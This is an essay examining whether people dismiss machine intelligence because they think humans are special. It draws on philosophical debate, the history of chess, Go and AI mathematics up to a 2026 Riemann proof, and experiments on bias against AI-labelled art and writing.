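Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias". Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this unfair because people who make the demand usually mean that an intelligent being must respond to feedback from its surroundings, and many of them would call some molluscs intelligent. Daniel Story adds that Chen and colleagues set a human standard themselves when they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and controlling a body may be one of those tasks.

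The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that a machine's behaviour cannot establish that it is intelligent. A giant table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, since even one that covered every sequence of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 would need 10<sup>300</sup> entries, and the visible universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin replied that the size is irrelevant, because the table shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence.

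He is right about that, but a real system cannot use the table, so it must produce its answers in some other way. Maudlin says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent.

Maudlin also denies that treating humans and machines differently is a bias. A shopper can normally recognize fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations. Similarly, Maudlin thinks we should ask more of a machine because we know that engineers built it and that it never grew up or went to school. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, since it would presumably have evolved. Someone protecting human uniqueness would have no reason to make that exception.

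In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we do not fully know how human minds produce what they do, and that we have no explanation of human behaviour that could replace intelligence. He says we do have such an explanation for LLMs, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text and this is enough to explain what they do. He accepts that machines could in principle have general intelligence, but wants evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

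No machine could meet that condition if its builders understood it completely. By the same standard, a complete explanation of the brain would give us reason to doubt that people are intelligent. Turing had compared this search for the mind to peeling an onion. People strip off each mental operation they can explain mechanically and look for the real mind underneath, and they may finally reach a skin with nothing inside. Knowing that a model predicts text also does not explain how it predicts text so well. Bergen told the university that "we do not understand why we were successful".

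Leiter's own objection is based on his view that judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons and then write opinions that mention only legal ones. He argues that because the opinions leave out the real reasons, a model trained on them decides cases more like a law student than a judge. One reader of Leiter Reports answered that this would show ignorance, not a lack of intelligence, since a brilliant foreigner who had read only the opinions would make the same mistakes.

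Another contributor argued that general intelligence requires goals of one's own, because in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task. On this view, a model without its own goals is a versatile tool, and the intelligence belongs to its user. A defender of the models replied that they already set themselves smaller goals while working on a problem, and that companies may be keeping them from forming larger ones because doing so would be a huge safety risk. If so, models lack this ability partly because companies chose to withhold it, and they could decide differently for the next product.

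One reader came close to Turing's "heads in the sand" objection. This person wrote that society will decide LLMs lack human intelligence because giving them the vote would be inconvenient, and that "therefore" they lack it. The argument may not have been serious, since the same reader defended the models against most of the other objections. Most of the doubters in the discussion based their objections on how models work, what they learn from or what they lack. Turing thought people seldom admitted to a fear of thinking machines, so he would have expected them to give other reasons whether or not they were afraid.

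### What intelligence is

Edward Feser, a Catholic philosopher, argues that Chen and colleagues never properly define intelligence. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, he says their definition would be circular because "cognitive" tasks are usually tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad. A miner who defines gold as yellow metal cannot use that definition to rule out pyrite. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He says that skill in mathematics or language results from this ability, but that something without the ability might imitate the skill.

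His complaints about the definition are reasonable, but there may be no precise definition. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to the article, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

Feser also says we already know that AI only simulates intelligence. He compares this to the tricks of the stage magicians Penn and Teller, which we know are not real magic, however convincing they become, because sleight of hand isn't the kind of method that could produce it. Following Searle, he says that computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand can't produce real magic, but people disagree about whether computation could produce thought, so the comparison cannot settle the matter.

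The distinction between syntax and semantics that Feser uses does not require a belief in souls, since Searle used it without one. A critic might attribute Feser's view to religion because he has written a book about immortal souls, but that would not show that his argument is wrong. To show that, the critic would have to find a mistake in one of its premises.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) that comparing an AI with one person is a category error, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Scientists depend on shared methods and institutions, and everyone depends on languages that people have developed over thousands of years. Infants learn through touch, movement and shared attention, whereas an LLM learns from text, and about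 80% of online text is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. They call the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence "more hype than insight".

Here a belief that humans differ in kind from machines does lead to an opinion about danger. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger write that the danger "is not that machines will out-think us tomorrow", and that inflated claims distract from bias, job losses and poor governance. They support the belief with research on how people learn and cooperate, but their inference is weaker than the research. If human intelligence is collective, the fair comparison is between groups of people and groups of machines. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate, but developers already run teams of AI agents that divide up work and check each other's results, much as Turing imagined in 1951. A single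 human also falls far short of humanity's collective intelligence but can still be dangerous.

### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that people who talk about "superhuman" AI have too low an opinion of humans. In September 2023 she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns that humans may lose control of such systems, how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes an AI tool as "dark inside". She fears that people who accept the label "superhuman" will forget what they value about being human and place less value on human choice and independence.

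Vallor and Bengio are partly using "superhuman" to mean two different things. A crane is superhuman at lifting, but nobody thinks it is more than a person. Bengio's warning requires only that machines become better than people at skills that give control, such as planning, persuasion and writing software. A machine could do all of these without empathy, and lacking it might make the machine more dangerous. Vallor could be right that "superhuman" is a bad word for such a machine, and Bengio could still be right to fear it.

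She agrees with Bengio that putting powerful, unreliable systems into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and that these systems urgently need better governance. She draws a sharp line between human minds and machines, but at least in her case, believing that humans are special has not led to complacency about all of AI's dangers.

### What researchers said in 2025

Some doubts about machine intelligence come from people who build it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. The panel behind it had 24 experienced researchers, who also asked the wider community for its views (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). According to AAAI (2025), 475 people answered the survey. About a fifth were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and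 19% worked in corporate research.

TechSpot reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. They knew the technology well, and many had careers that would benefit from optimism about it, so wounded pride is not an obvious explanation for their doubt. But they answered before most of the results that Chen and colleagues relied on, and well before the AI proofs of 2026. Their answers also concerned only current approaches, and someone who expected those to fall short could still expect another method to succeed.

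Some people with such doubts still took the danger seriously. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the report, criticized the vast investments in scaling, but he had also been warning for years that people could lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

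## Chess, Go and mathematics: changing the test after the machine passes

When a machine does something that people thought required intelligence, they can conclude either that the machine is intelligent or that the task never required intelligence. The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Critics of this habit usually blame human pride, but watching a machine do a task may also give people good reason to decide that the task was a poor test.

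### Tesler's remark and McCorduck's history

The best-known statement of the AI effect is the half-joking Tesler's Theorem, which holds that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recorded it in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), but Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on early user interfaces, says in his *CV* that this is a misquotation. He says his words, in about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so when a machine or an animal can do something, they have to call it something other than intelligence.

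The wording Hofstadter recorded is about what people call AI, and it can be true even if nobody feels threatened. Researchers once treated reading printed text and recognizing speech as central AI problems, but when programs could do both reliably, companies sold them as ordinary software. Tesler's own wording is about intelligence, and he traces the habit to a belief that humans differ in kind from machines and animals.

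Pamela McCorduck described both patterns in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, also first published in 1979. Whenever a program did something new, such as playing good draughts, critics said it was not thinking. She also noticed an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorbed AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems.

### Chess, from 1957 to 1997

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), pointing out that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten a chess program that Simon helped to write. He argued that strong players see at once which part of the board matters, without counting through possible moves, and he doubted that a program following rules could do this.

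In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and AI researchers were delighted. He replied that he had described the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers could not play chess well. He was also a weak player, so his defeat showed little about what it takes to beat a champion.

In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that it seemed far-fetched to him even then, though he admits that hindsight may be deceiving him.

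In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. Chabris records in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov lost a second match 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but could do nothing except play chess.

Hofstadter had already stopped treating chess as a test after the 1996 match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times. "Now, I realize it doesn't." In 1979 he had considered chess a creative pursuit like music or literature. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, which reprints the Times story, he now ranked it below them because it lacks their emotional depth. He said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level.

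John Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument, called chess trivial because both players can see everything on the board, so every position has a best move. By that reasoning Go is trivial too, and in practice nobody can work out the best move in most chess positions. But Searle had never thought that winning at chess would show that a machine could think, so he was not changing his test.

Simon admitted that he had expected a champion program to search more selectively and rely less on brute force. He still said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking."

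Deep Blue impressed Kasparov at first. In the opening game of their 1996 match, it gave up a pawn for no immediate gain, which Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move" in *The day that I sensed a new kind of intelligence*. He later learned that the computer had simply calculated ahead to the point where it won the pawn back. In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is.

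The AI researcher Drew McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, or at most a "little bit" so, because it could not recognize a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) rejected the popular argument that it was unintelligent because it searched blindly. He pointed out that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single nerve cell. If grandmasters unconsciously compare the board with 10,000 positions they have studied, we call the result insight because neither we nor they can see the steps. We would call the same comparisons mechanical if a computer made them, because we could see every one.

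Hofstadter and McDermott both compared Deep Blue to an aircraft. Hofstadter said that a program can play chess without deep thinking, just as people can fly without flapping wings. McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. They agreed about how the machine worked but disagreed about whether that counted as thinking.

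### AlphaGo and Hofstadter's change of mind

After Kasparov's win in 1996, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and brute force alone had never produced a strong program. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games, then by playing against itself. It used what it had learned to pick out promising moves and searched mainly among those. This was close to the skill that Dreyfus had said programs lacked, but he was mainly criticizing programs built from rules written by people, and AlphaGo had learned the skill from examples.

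In the second game, commentators at first took AlphaGo's Move 37 for a mistake. Lee said later that he had thought of the program as merely a machine calculating probabilities until he saw that move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said. People who had dismissed Deep Blue as blind search needed a different reason to dismiss AlphaGo, though they could still say it was narrow, as McDermott had said of Deep Blue.

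By 2023 Hofstadter had stopped looking for a new test. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* excerpts an interview from that June in which he listed what machines had achieved, from Deep Blue and Go to translation and "even writing poetry". He called it traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He thought AI systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but might soon be far more intelligent. He also thought they could conceivably destroy humanity.

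Hofstadter's explanation of his earlier view is relevant to the claim that people dismiss AI because they think humans are special. He had never seen any reason in principle why a machine could not rival a human mind. But he had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and he concluded that humanlike machines were hundreds of years away. "I wasn't worried about it," he said. His low opinion of machines did lead to a lack of concern about them, but he attributed that opinion to his experience of rigid computers. Turing had explained many people's doubts the same way.

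Pride may also have played a part. Hofstadter said that the new systems made him feel "extremely inferior", and he had clearly wanted music and literature to remain human. His strong wish for humans to be special may have delayed him, but he accepted the evidence and changed his mind when machines began to write poetry.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. The best AI model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to show further progress.

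FrontierMath requires answers that a computer can check, so a sceptic could object that finding an answer is different from proving it. For the second round of the First Proof project, which tested proofs, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online. Experts refereed proofs by four AI systems that used models available in May 2026. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten.

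AI systems also began to settle famous open questions. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős and a proof in September of the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow. Expectations changed quickly. As recently as December 2025, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the leading mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription.

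The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the distribution of prime numbers stays close to the pattern mathematicians expect on average. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude made progress on a related problem, and Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

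The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organizations responsible for Lean confirmed by the next day that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. Other mathematicians ran it themselves, using several checking programs in case one had a fault.

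No human has read the whole proof. Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### What mathematicians say is left for people

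Some mathematicians accept that machines have overtaken them. Yates expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized that "AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He compares it to Move 37, and says that losing the hypothesis as an open problem was like waking up to find that a familiar mountain had vanished. David Bessis left mathematical research more than 15 years ago. Two days before the announcement, he told students in Paris that the "theorem economy", in which mathematicians earn their standing by proving theorems, was falling. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that "something huge" has ended, "and it's not coming back".

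Others say that people should now concentrate on understanding. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a pipeline that starts with producing and checking a proof. Someone then has to explain the proof, other mathematicians have to absorb and accept it, and finally the result has to enter the textbooks, "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the most valuable and the least suited to AI.

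*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a similar view from Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They expect mathematicians to stop competing over who proved what, and to value judgment, vision and communication instead. "There is no race with AI to win," they tell young mathematicians. Etingof has been a part-time consultant for Anthropic since July, but says he held these views before then.

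Another possibility is that people will decide what to study. In August Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that his company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Proving a hypothesis from 1859 does not meet either standard. *The month AI conquered math*, which quotes him, goes further and predicts that mathematics will survive for humans because they can always move "up the ladder of abstraction". No result could refute that prediction, because whatever machines learned to do, someone could point to a higher level of abstraction.

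Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, calls her essay "An existential crisis of a post", which suggests an identity threat. De Toffoli and Duede report that aspiring mathematicians are particularly worried that nobody will need them, which is a realistic threat. Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, is more hopeful about how mathematicians can work with AI, but he concedes in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) that for students and early-career researchers the future "feels dangerously uncertain".

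### Telling pride from learning

People might drop a test because they want to keep something for humans. When Kasparov came back to beat Deep Blue in 1996, many commentators were openly relieved, and Science Musings (1996) interpreted this as a fear that human minds and the computer are "more alike than we care to admit". In *Why the Deep Blues?*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier recalls that people talked a lot about whether humans were still special after the computer's later victory. These reactions show that people connected chess with human standing, but not that anyone changed their test for that reason.

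People might also drop a test because of what they have learned. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a champion program would need something like human judgment. Even Simon, who had no wish to deny that machines can think, had thought so. Deep Blue showed that fast search with a good method of scoring positions was enough, and it could do nothing except play chess. It was therefore sensible to conclude that chess is a poor test of general intelligence.

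McDermott's argument is a reason not to take this too far, because any machine will look less intelligent once people know how it works. A critic who rejects every test once someone explains how a machine passed it has learned nothing about any particular test.

Another weakness of the public record is that the people who proposed a test are often not the people who later reject it. If one philosopher says that chess requires intelligence and another says, thirty years later, that it does not, neither has changed their mind. Hofstadter is a useful case because he stated his views in 1979, 1996 and 2023. Experiments can also help, such as those in which Santoro and Monin found that reading about AI makes people rate distinctively human traits as more essential to being human.

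Four questions help to separate pride from learning in a particular case:

- Did the critic, or anyone else, state the new test before a machine passed the old one?
- Do people have to pass the new test too?
- Does the reason for dropping the old test come from how the machine passed it?
- Could a machine pass the new test, and would the critic then give way?

### The Riemann proof as a worked example

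In their essay, De Toffoli and Duede call the Riemann proof an "empty triumph". They argue that mathematicians can in principle check an ordinary proof without trusting anyone, and that it gives them ideas they can share and build on. They conclude that a proof should be something people can understand, and that one only a computer can follow lacks much of what makes proofs valuable.

The demand for understanding is much older than the Riemann proof. In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the measure of success was "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". In April 2026 Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He urged mathematicians to say right away whatever they would want to say when it happened. In August Tao warned that a major result might get a verified proof that nobody could explain.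 AI was already proving theorems by then, so his warning is weaker evidence that the demand is old than Thurston's remark is.

But some of the standard is new. De Toffoli and Duede themselves write that the flood of AI-generated formal proofs might lead mathematicians to "articulate a new ideal". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered $1 million for a solution in 2000, did not foresee the problem. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether to pay, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

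Mathematicians have demanded understanding from people too, though not strictly. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because nobody could follow it all by hand, even though the computer had done only routine work and the ideas came from two humans. They came to accept it anyway. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills more than 10,000 journal pages and was written by many people. Hardly anyone could understand all of it, but different specialists understand different parts. Nobody could say the same of Alpöge's code when he released it.

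The objection also follows from how the machine succeeded. Until recently, anyone who proved a major theorem normally understood why it was true, so people could treat the proof as a sign of understanding. Alpöge's code showed that a proof can come without that understanding. Tao says more generally that mathematicians' goals used to advance together, and that AI can meet one without the others.

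A machine could pass the new test, or at least help people pass it. According to McBurnett, within ten days of the announcement a team at Anthropic working with Claude had cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had also published a 265-page explanation that AI systems wrote under his direction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. If mathematicians come to understand the full proof in the same way, De Toffoli and Duede should withdraw the charge that it is empty.

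Philosophers haven't settled what understanding is. An essay in Boston Review lists their recent definitions, and no two agree. A critic could therefore reject any explanation as falling short of real understanding. If success in Tao's later stages means acceptance by human mathematicians, a machine also can't achieve that alone, however capable it becomes.

On balance, this objection looks more like learning than pride. It rests on a value that mathematicians have long held and have applied, if unevenly, to one another. It concerns what a proof is worth to people, not whether the machine is intelligent, so it is not quite a case of the AI effect. Someone can find the proof empty and still agree with Yates that AI has overtaken humans at proving theorems.

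The introduction to De Toffoli and Duede's essay blurs this distinction. It says that the AI proofs give people no insight and concludes, "It seems mathematics is not under threat after all!" But whether mathematicians keep their jobs depends on what universities and companies will pay for, and some may accept correct results that nobody understands.

### What supported the sceptics

Optimists gave people good reason to doubt them. Simon expected his prediction about chess to come true within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

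Sceptics made bad predictions too. In 1996 McDermott told his students that computers would not be able to challenge the best chess players for many years, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following year. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, but it took only nineteen. The early failures were a reason to distrust confident timetables, but not to expect progress to always be slow.

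People also see minds where there are none. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's words into questions. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask them to say more about their family. Many users believed it understood them, even after he explained how it worked. This tendency, called anthropomorphism, justifies changing a test. After ELIZA, anyone who had thought that holding a conversation proves understanding had good reason to ask for a longer conversation or harder questions.

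ELIZA could not do much else, whereas today's systems can prove theorems that generations of mathematicians failed to prove. But these successes can give a misleading picture of what AI can usually do. Tao points out that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often do not disclose how many attempts a result took, how much computing it needed or how much people helped.

Current systems also still get some easy questions wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and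 extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and miss its worst. This supports McDermott's view that intelligence requires breadth, a requirement he stated in 1997, long before these models existed. But Kelly and colleagues based their questions on known failures, so the results show where models are weak, not how often they fail in ordinary use. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison would have to test them repeatedly in the same way.

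## Experiments on how people defend human traits and mark down machine work

The people who stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence had also learned how Deep Blue worked, so we can't fully tell from the history of AI whether pride or this new knowledge changed their minds. Psychologists can better separate the two with experiments. They can show everyone the same painting or story and tell only some of them, chosen at random, that a machine made it. They can also give one group news about AI and another group something else to read, then compare how the two groups think about humans.

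### Traits that people call essential

Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories often sounded defensive and soon turned to what AI still could not do. In five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023, they investigated whether news about AI changes people's idea of what it is to be human (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

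They began with a list of 20 traits, half of which they thought humans now share with AI.

| Group | Traits |
|---|---|
| Shared with AI | Logic, language, communication, memory, calculation, following rules, predicting the future, telling faces apart, and sensing sound and temperature |
| Distinctive of humans | Love, happiness, desires, beliefs, humour, morality, spirituality, culture, personality and relationships |

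To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI are of each trait. People rated humans as more capable of all 20, even computation, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

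The later studies examined whether people might react the same way to any nonhuman thing that reminds them of a person, or might be guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Santoro and Monin concluded that neither explained the result. In the last study, telling people that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to rate the shared traits, such as logic, as less essential after reading about AI. Instead, they report in a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that people gave more weight to love and morality without giving less to logic. In the AI effect, people would think less of logic, as some did of chess after Deep Blue. Santoro and Monin also asked what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence, and a person can think love more essential than before and still consider a computer very intelligent.

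Santoro and Monin explain their effect with social identity theory, according to which people define their own group by contrast with others. They think AI has become one of these other groups and threatens people's sense of being unique. But contrast can affect people's answers without any threat. Someone who has just read about motorcycles will probably mention pedals when asked what is essential to a bicycle, even if they feel no threat from motorcycles.

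The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Monin suspects the effect has since spread well beyond the laboratory, but he and Santoro wonder whether people who use AI tools every day still feel threatened.

*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) points the other way. Participants rated their own ability to act and to feel, and how uniquely human these abilities are, before and after seeing answers from a language model. Afterwards they rated their own abilities more highly but considered them less uniquely human. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because a trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them, as breathing is. Still, people determined to defend human uniqueness would be unlikely to see these abilities as less uniquely human after reading a few answers from a chatbot.

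### The same artwork under two labels

People have more reason to defend art than logic, because many think of art as distinctly human. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) call artistic creativity "one of the last frontiers of the human uniqueness narrative". They ran four experiments with 1,708 participants. Each participant judged two works and was told that a human had made one and AI the other. This was false in at least the first three experiments, where both works came from the same kind of maker. Hedrih (2023) gives the details in *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*.

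| Participants | Works | Response to the work labelled AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 206 Dutch students | Two pieces of music, both by AI | Less awe |
| 298 UK residents | Two paintings, both by a human | Less awe, and seemed less creative |
| 404 UK residents | Two paintings, both by an AI system called AICAN | Less awe, but only among people who believed strongly that creativity is uniquely human |
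| 800 UK residents | Two posters of artworks | Less awe, seemed less creative and less worth buying, especially to people with that belief |

The label alone made the difference, but it could have done so for many reasons that don't require believing humans are special. People may feel sorry for artists who are losing work, dislike technology companies, or assume that a machine's picture took no effort.

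The last two experiments are the most important because they help test rival explanations. Millet and colleagues used a five-item scale to measure the belief that creativity is uniquely human. If sympathy for artists explained the whole result, people who scored low on the scale should have marked down work labeled as AI-made about as much as people who scored high. In the third experiment, low scorers did not mark it down. The size of the penalty therefore depends on the belief, which makes the belief a moderator. Any rival explanation based on sympathy or dislike has to account for why those feelings would be concentrated among people who hold this belief.

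Millet and colleagues assigned the labels at random but could not assign people's beliefs. A person who already dislikes AI might therefore both agree that machines cannot create and mark down their work. To rule this out, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the belief that machines cannot create before showing people the art.

It is also unclear whether pride contributes to the low ratings. Someone who sincerely believes that only humans can create must conclude that a machine's painting isn't creative and rate it low, whether or not they feel threatened. The results on awe are harder to explain this way, since people feel awe at canyons and thunderstorms without thinking them creative. The belief seems to have affected how people responded to the picture, not only how they classified it. But they reported their awe by choosing between two works, and some may have used the choice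 to express an opinion about AI.

Millet and colleagues write that marking down AI art "appears to serve a shaken anthropocentric worldview". Hedrih notes that it is still unknown why believers in human specialness mark it down, and that all the participants came from two wealthy Western countries.

### How much depends on the comparison

Asking people to choose between two works can make a slight preference look like a strong one. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 participants, and found that people's bias against art labelled AI-made depended partly on how they were asked to judge it. In the first experiment, 119 people rated 28 images, half of them randomly labelled AI-made. They rated the images with that label lower on every measure, though more than 70% said they could not have told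 the images apart without labels. The gap was largest for how expensive and how skilful an image seemed.

In the second experiment, some of the 415 participants saw only images labelled AI-made, and the others saw the same images without labels, so nobody compared images with different labels. The AI label again lowered ratings of price and skill, but the differences in complexity and colour were no longer reliable. People who saw the AI label were less likely to call the images art, though 87% of them still accepted the vast majority as art.

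A buyer has good reason to pay less for an image if a program can produce a thousand more like it. But an image's brightness and colour don't depend on who made it, and people in the first experiment still rated the same images as slightly less bright and less colourful under the AI label. That difference is plainly a bias, though in Horton and colleagues' experiment it was much smaller than the penalty on price or skill. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes a similar result from the researcher Alwin de Rooij, who analysed nearly 200 effect sizes from earlier studies and found that knowing an image is AI-made changes even how people perceive its colour and brightness.

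In two further experiments, Horton and colleagues found that people rated a painting labelled human-made more highly if they had just seen one labelled AI-made than if they had just seen another labelled human-made. This resembles Santoro and Monin's effect, in that a contrast with AI raised people's opinion of something human.

### Sixteen attempts with stories and poems

The largest set of experiments concerns creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and published their plans in advance so they could not adjust them to fit the results. In nearly all the experiments, people read a piece by ChatGPT. Some learned that an AI had written it, while others believed it was by a poet or a participant in an earlier study. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative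 Writing, Berg Research Finds*, people who thought AI was involved rated the writing 6.2% lower on average.

Most of the experiments were attempts to make this penalty larger or smaller. Raj and colleagues tried the following:

- They varied the writing, using poems and prose, first and third person, sad and happy subjects, and human, animal, alien and robot characters.
- They asked some readers to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality and coherence.
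- They gave some readers an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities.
- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture.
- They described the AI as a tool that a person had used.

None of the changes tested reliably reduced the penalty. Stories about aliens received a smaller penalty in one experiment but not in the next. Making the AI seem more human increased the penalty once but made no difference in two repetitions.

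The articles did not reduce the penalty for the AI label, which may count against the claim that people dismiss AI because they underrate it. A separate test had confirmed that the article on emotional abilities raised people's opinion of what AI could do, yet its readers penalized the label as much as anyone else did. However, a single article might have been too weak to change a lasting impression.

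The penalty also applied to good writing. In the final experiment, Raj and colleagues used prizewinning short stories by human authors. Readers liked the stories less if they thought an AI had written them, and the drop was almost the same if they thought a person had written them with AI's help.

Raj and colleagues examined why the label lowered ratings. In every experiment that measured how authentic the writing seemed, perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the lower ratings. Two of these experiments, with about 900 participants each, also measured identity threat, which did not account for them.

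This study is one of the few direct tests of whether wounded pride makes people give machine work low ratings, and its results went against the idea. Turing would have replied that people seldom admit to wounded pride, and a questionnaire can only record what they admit.

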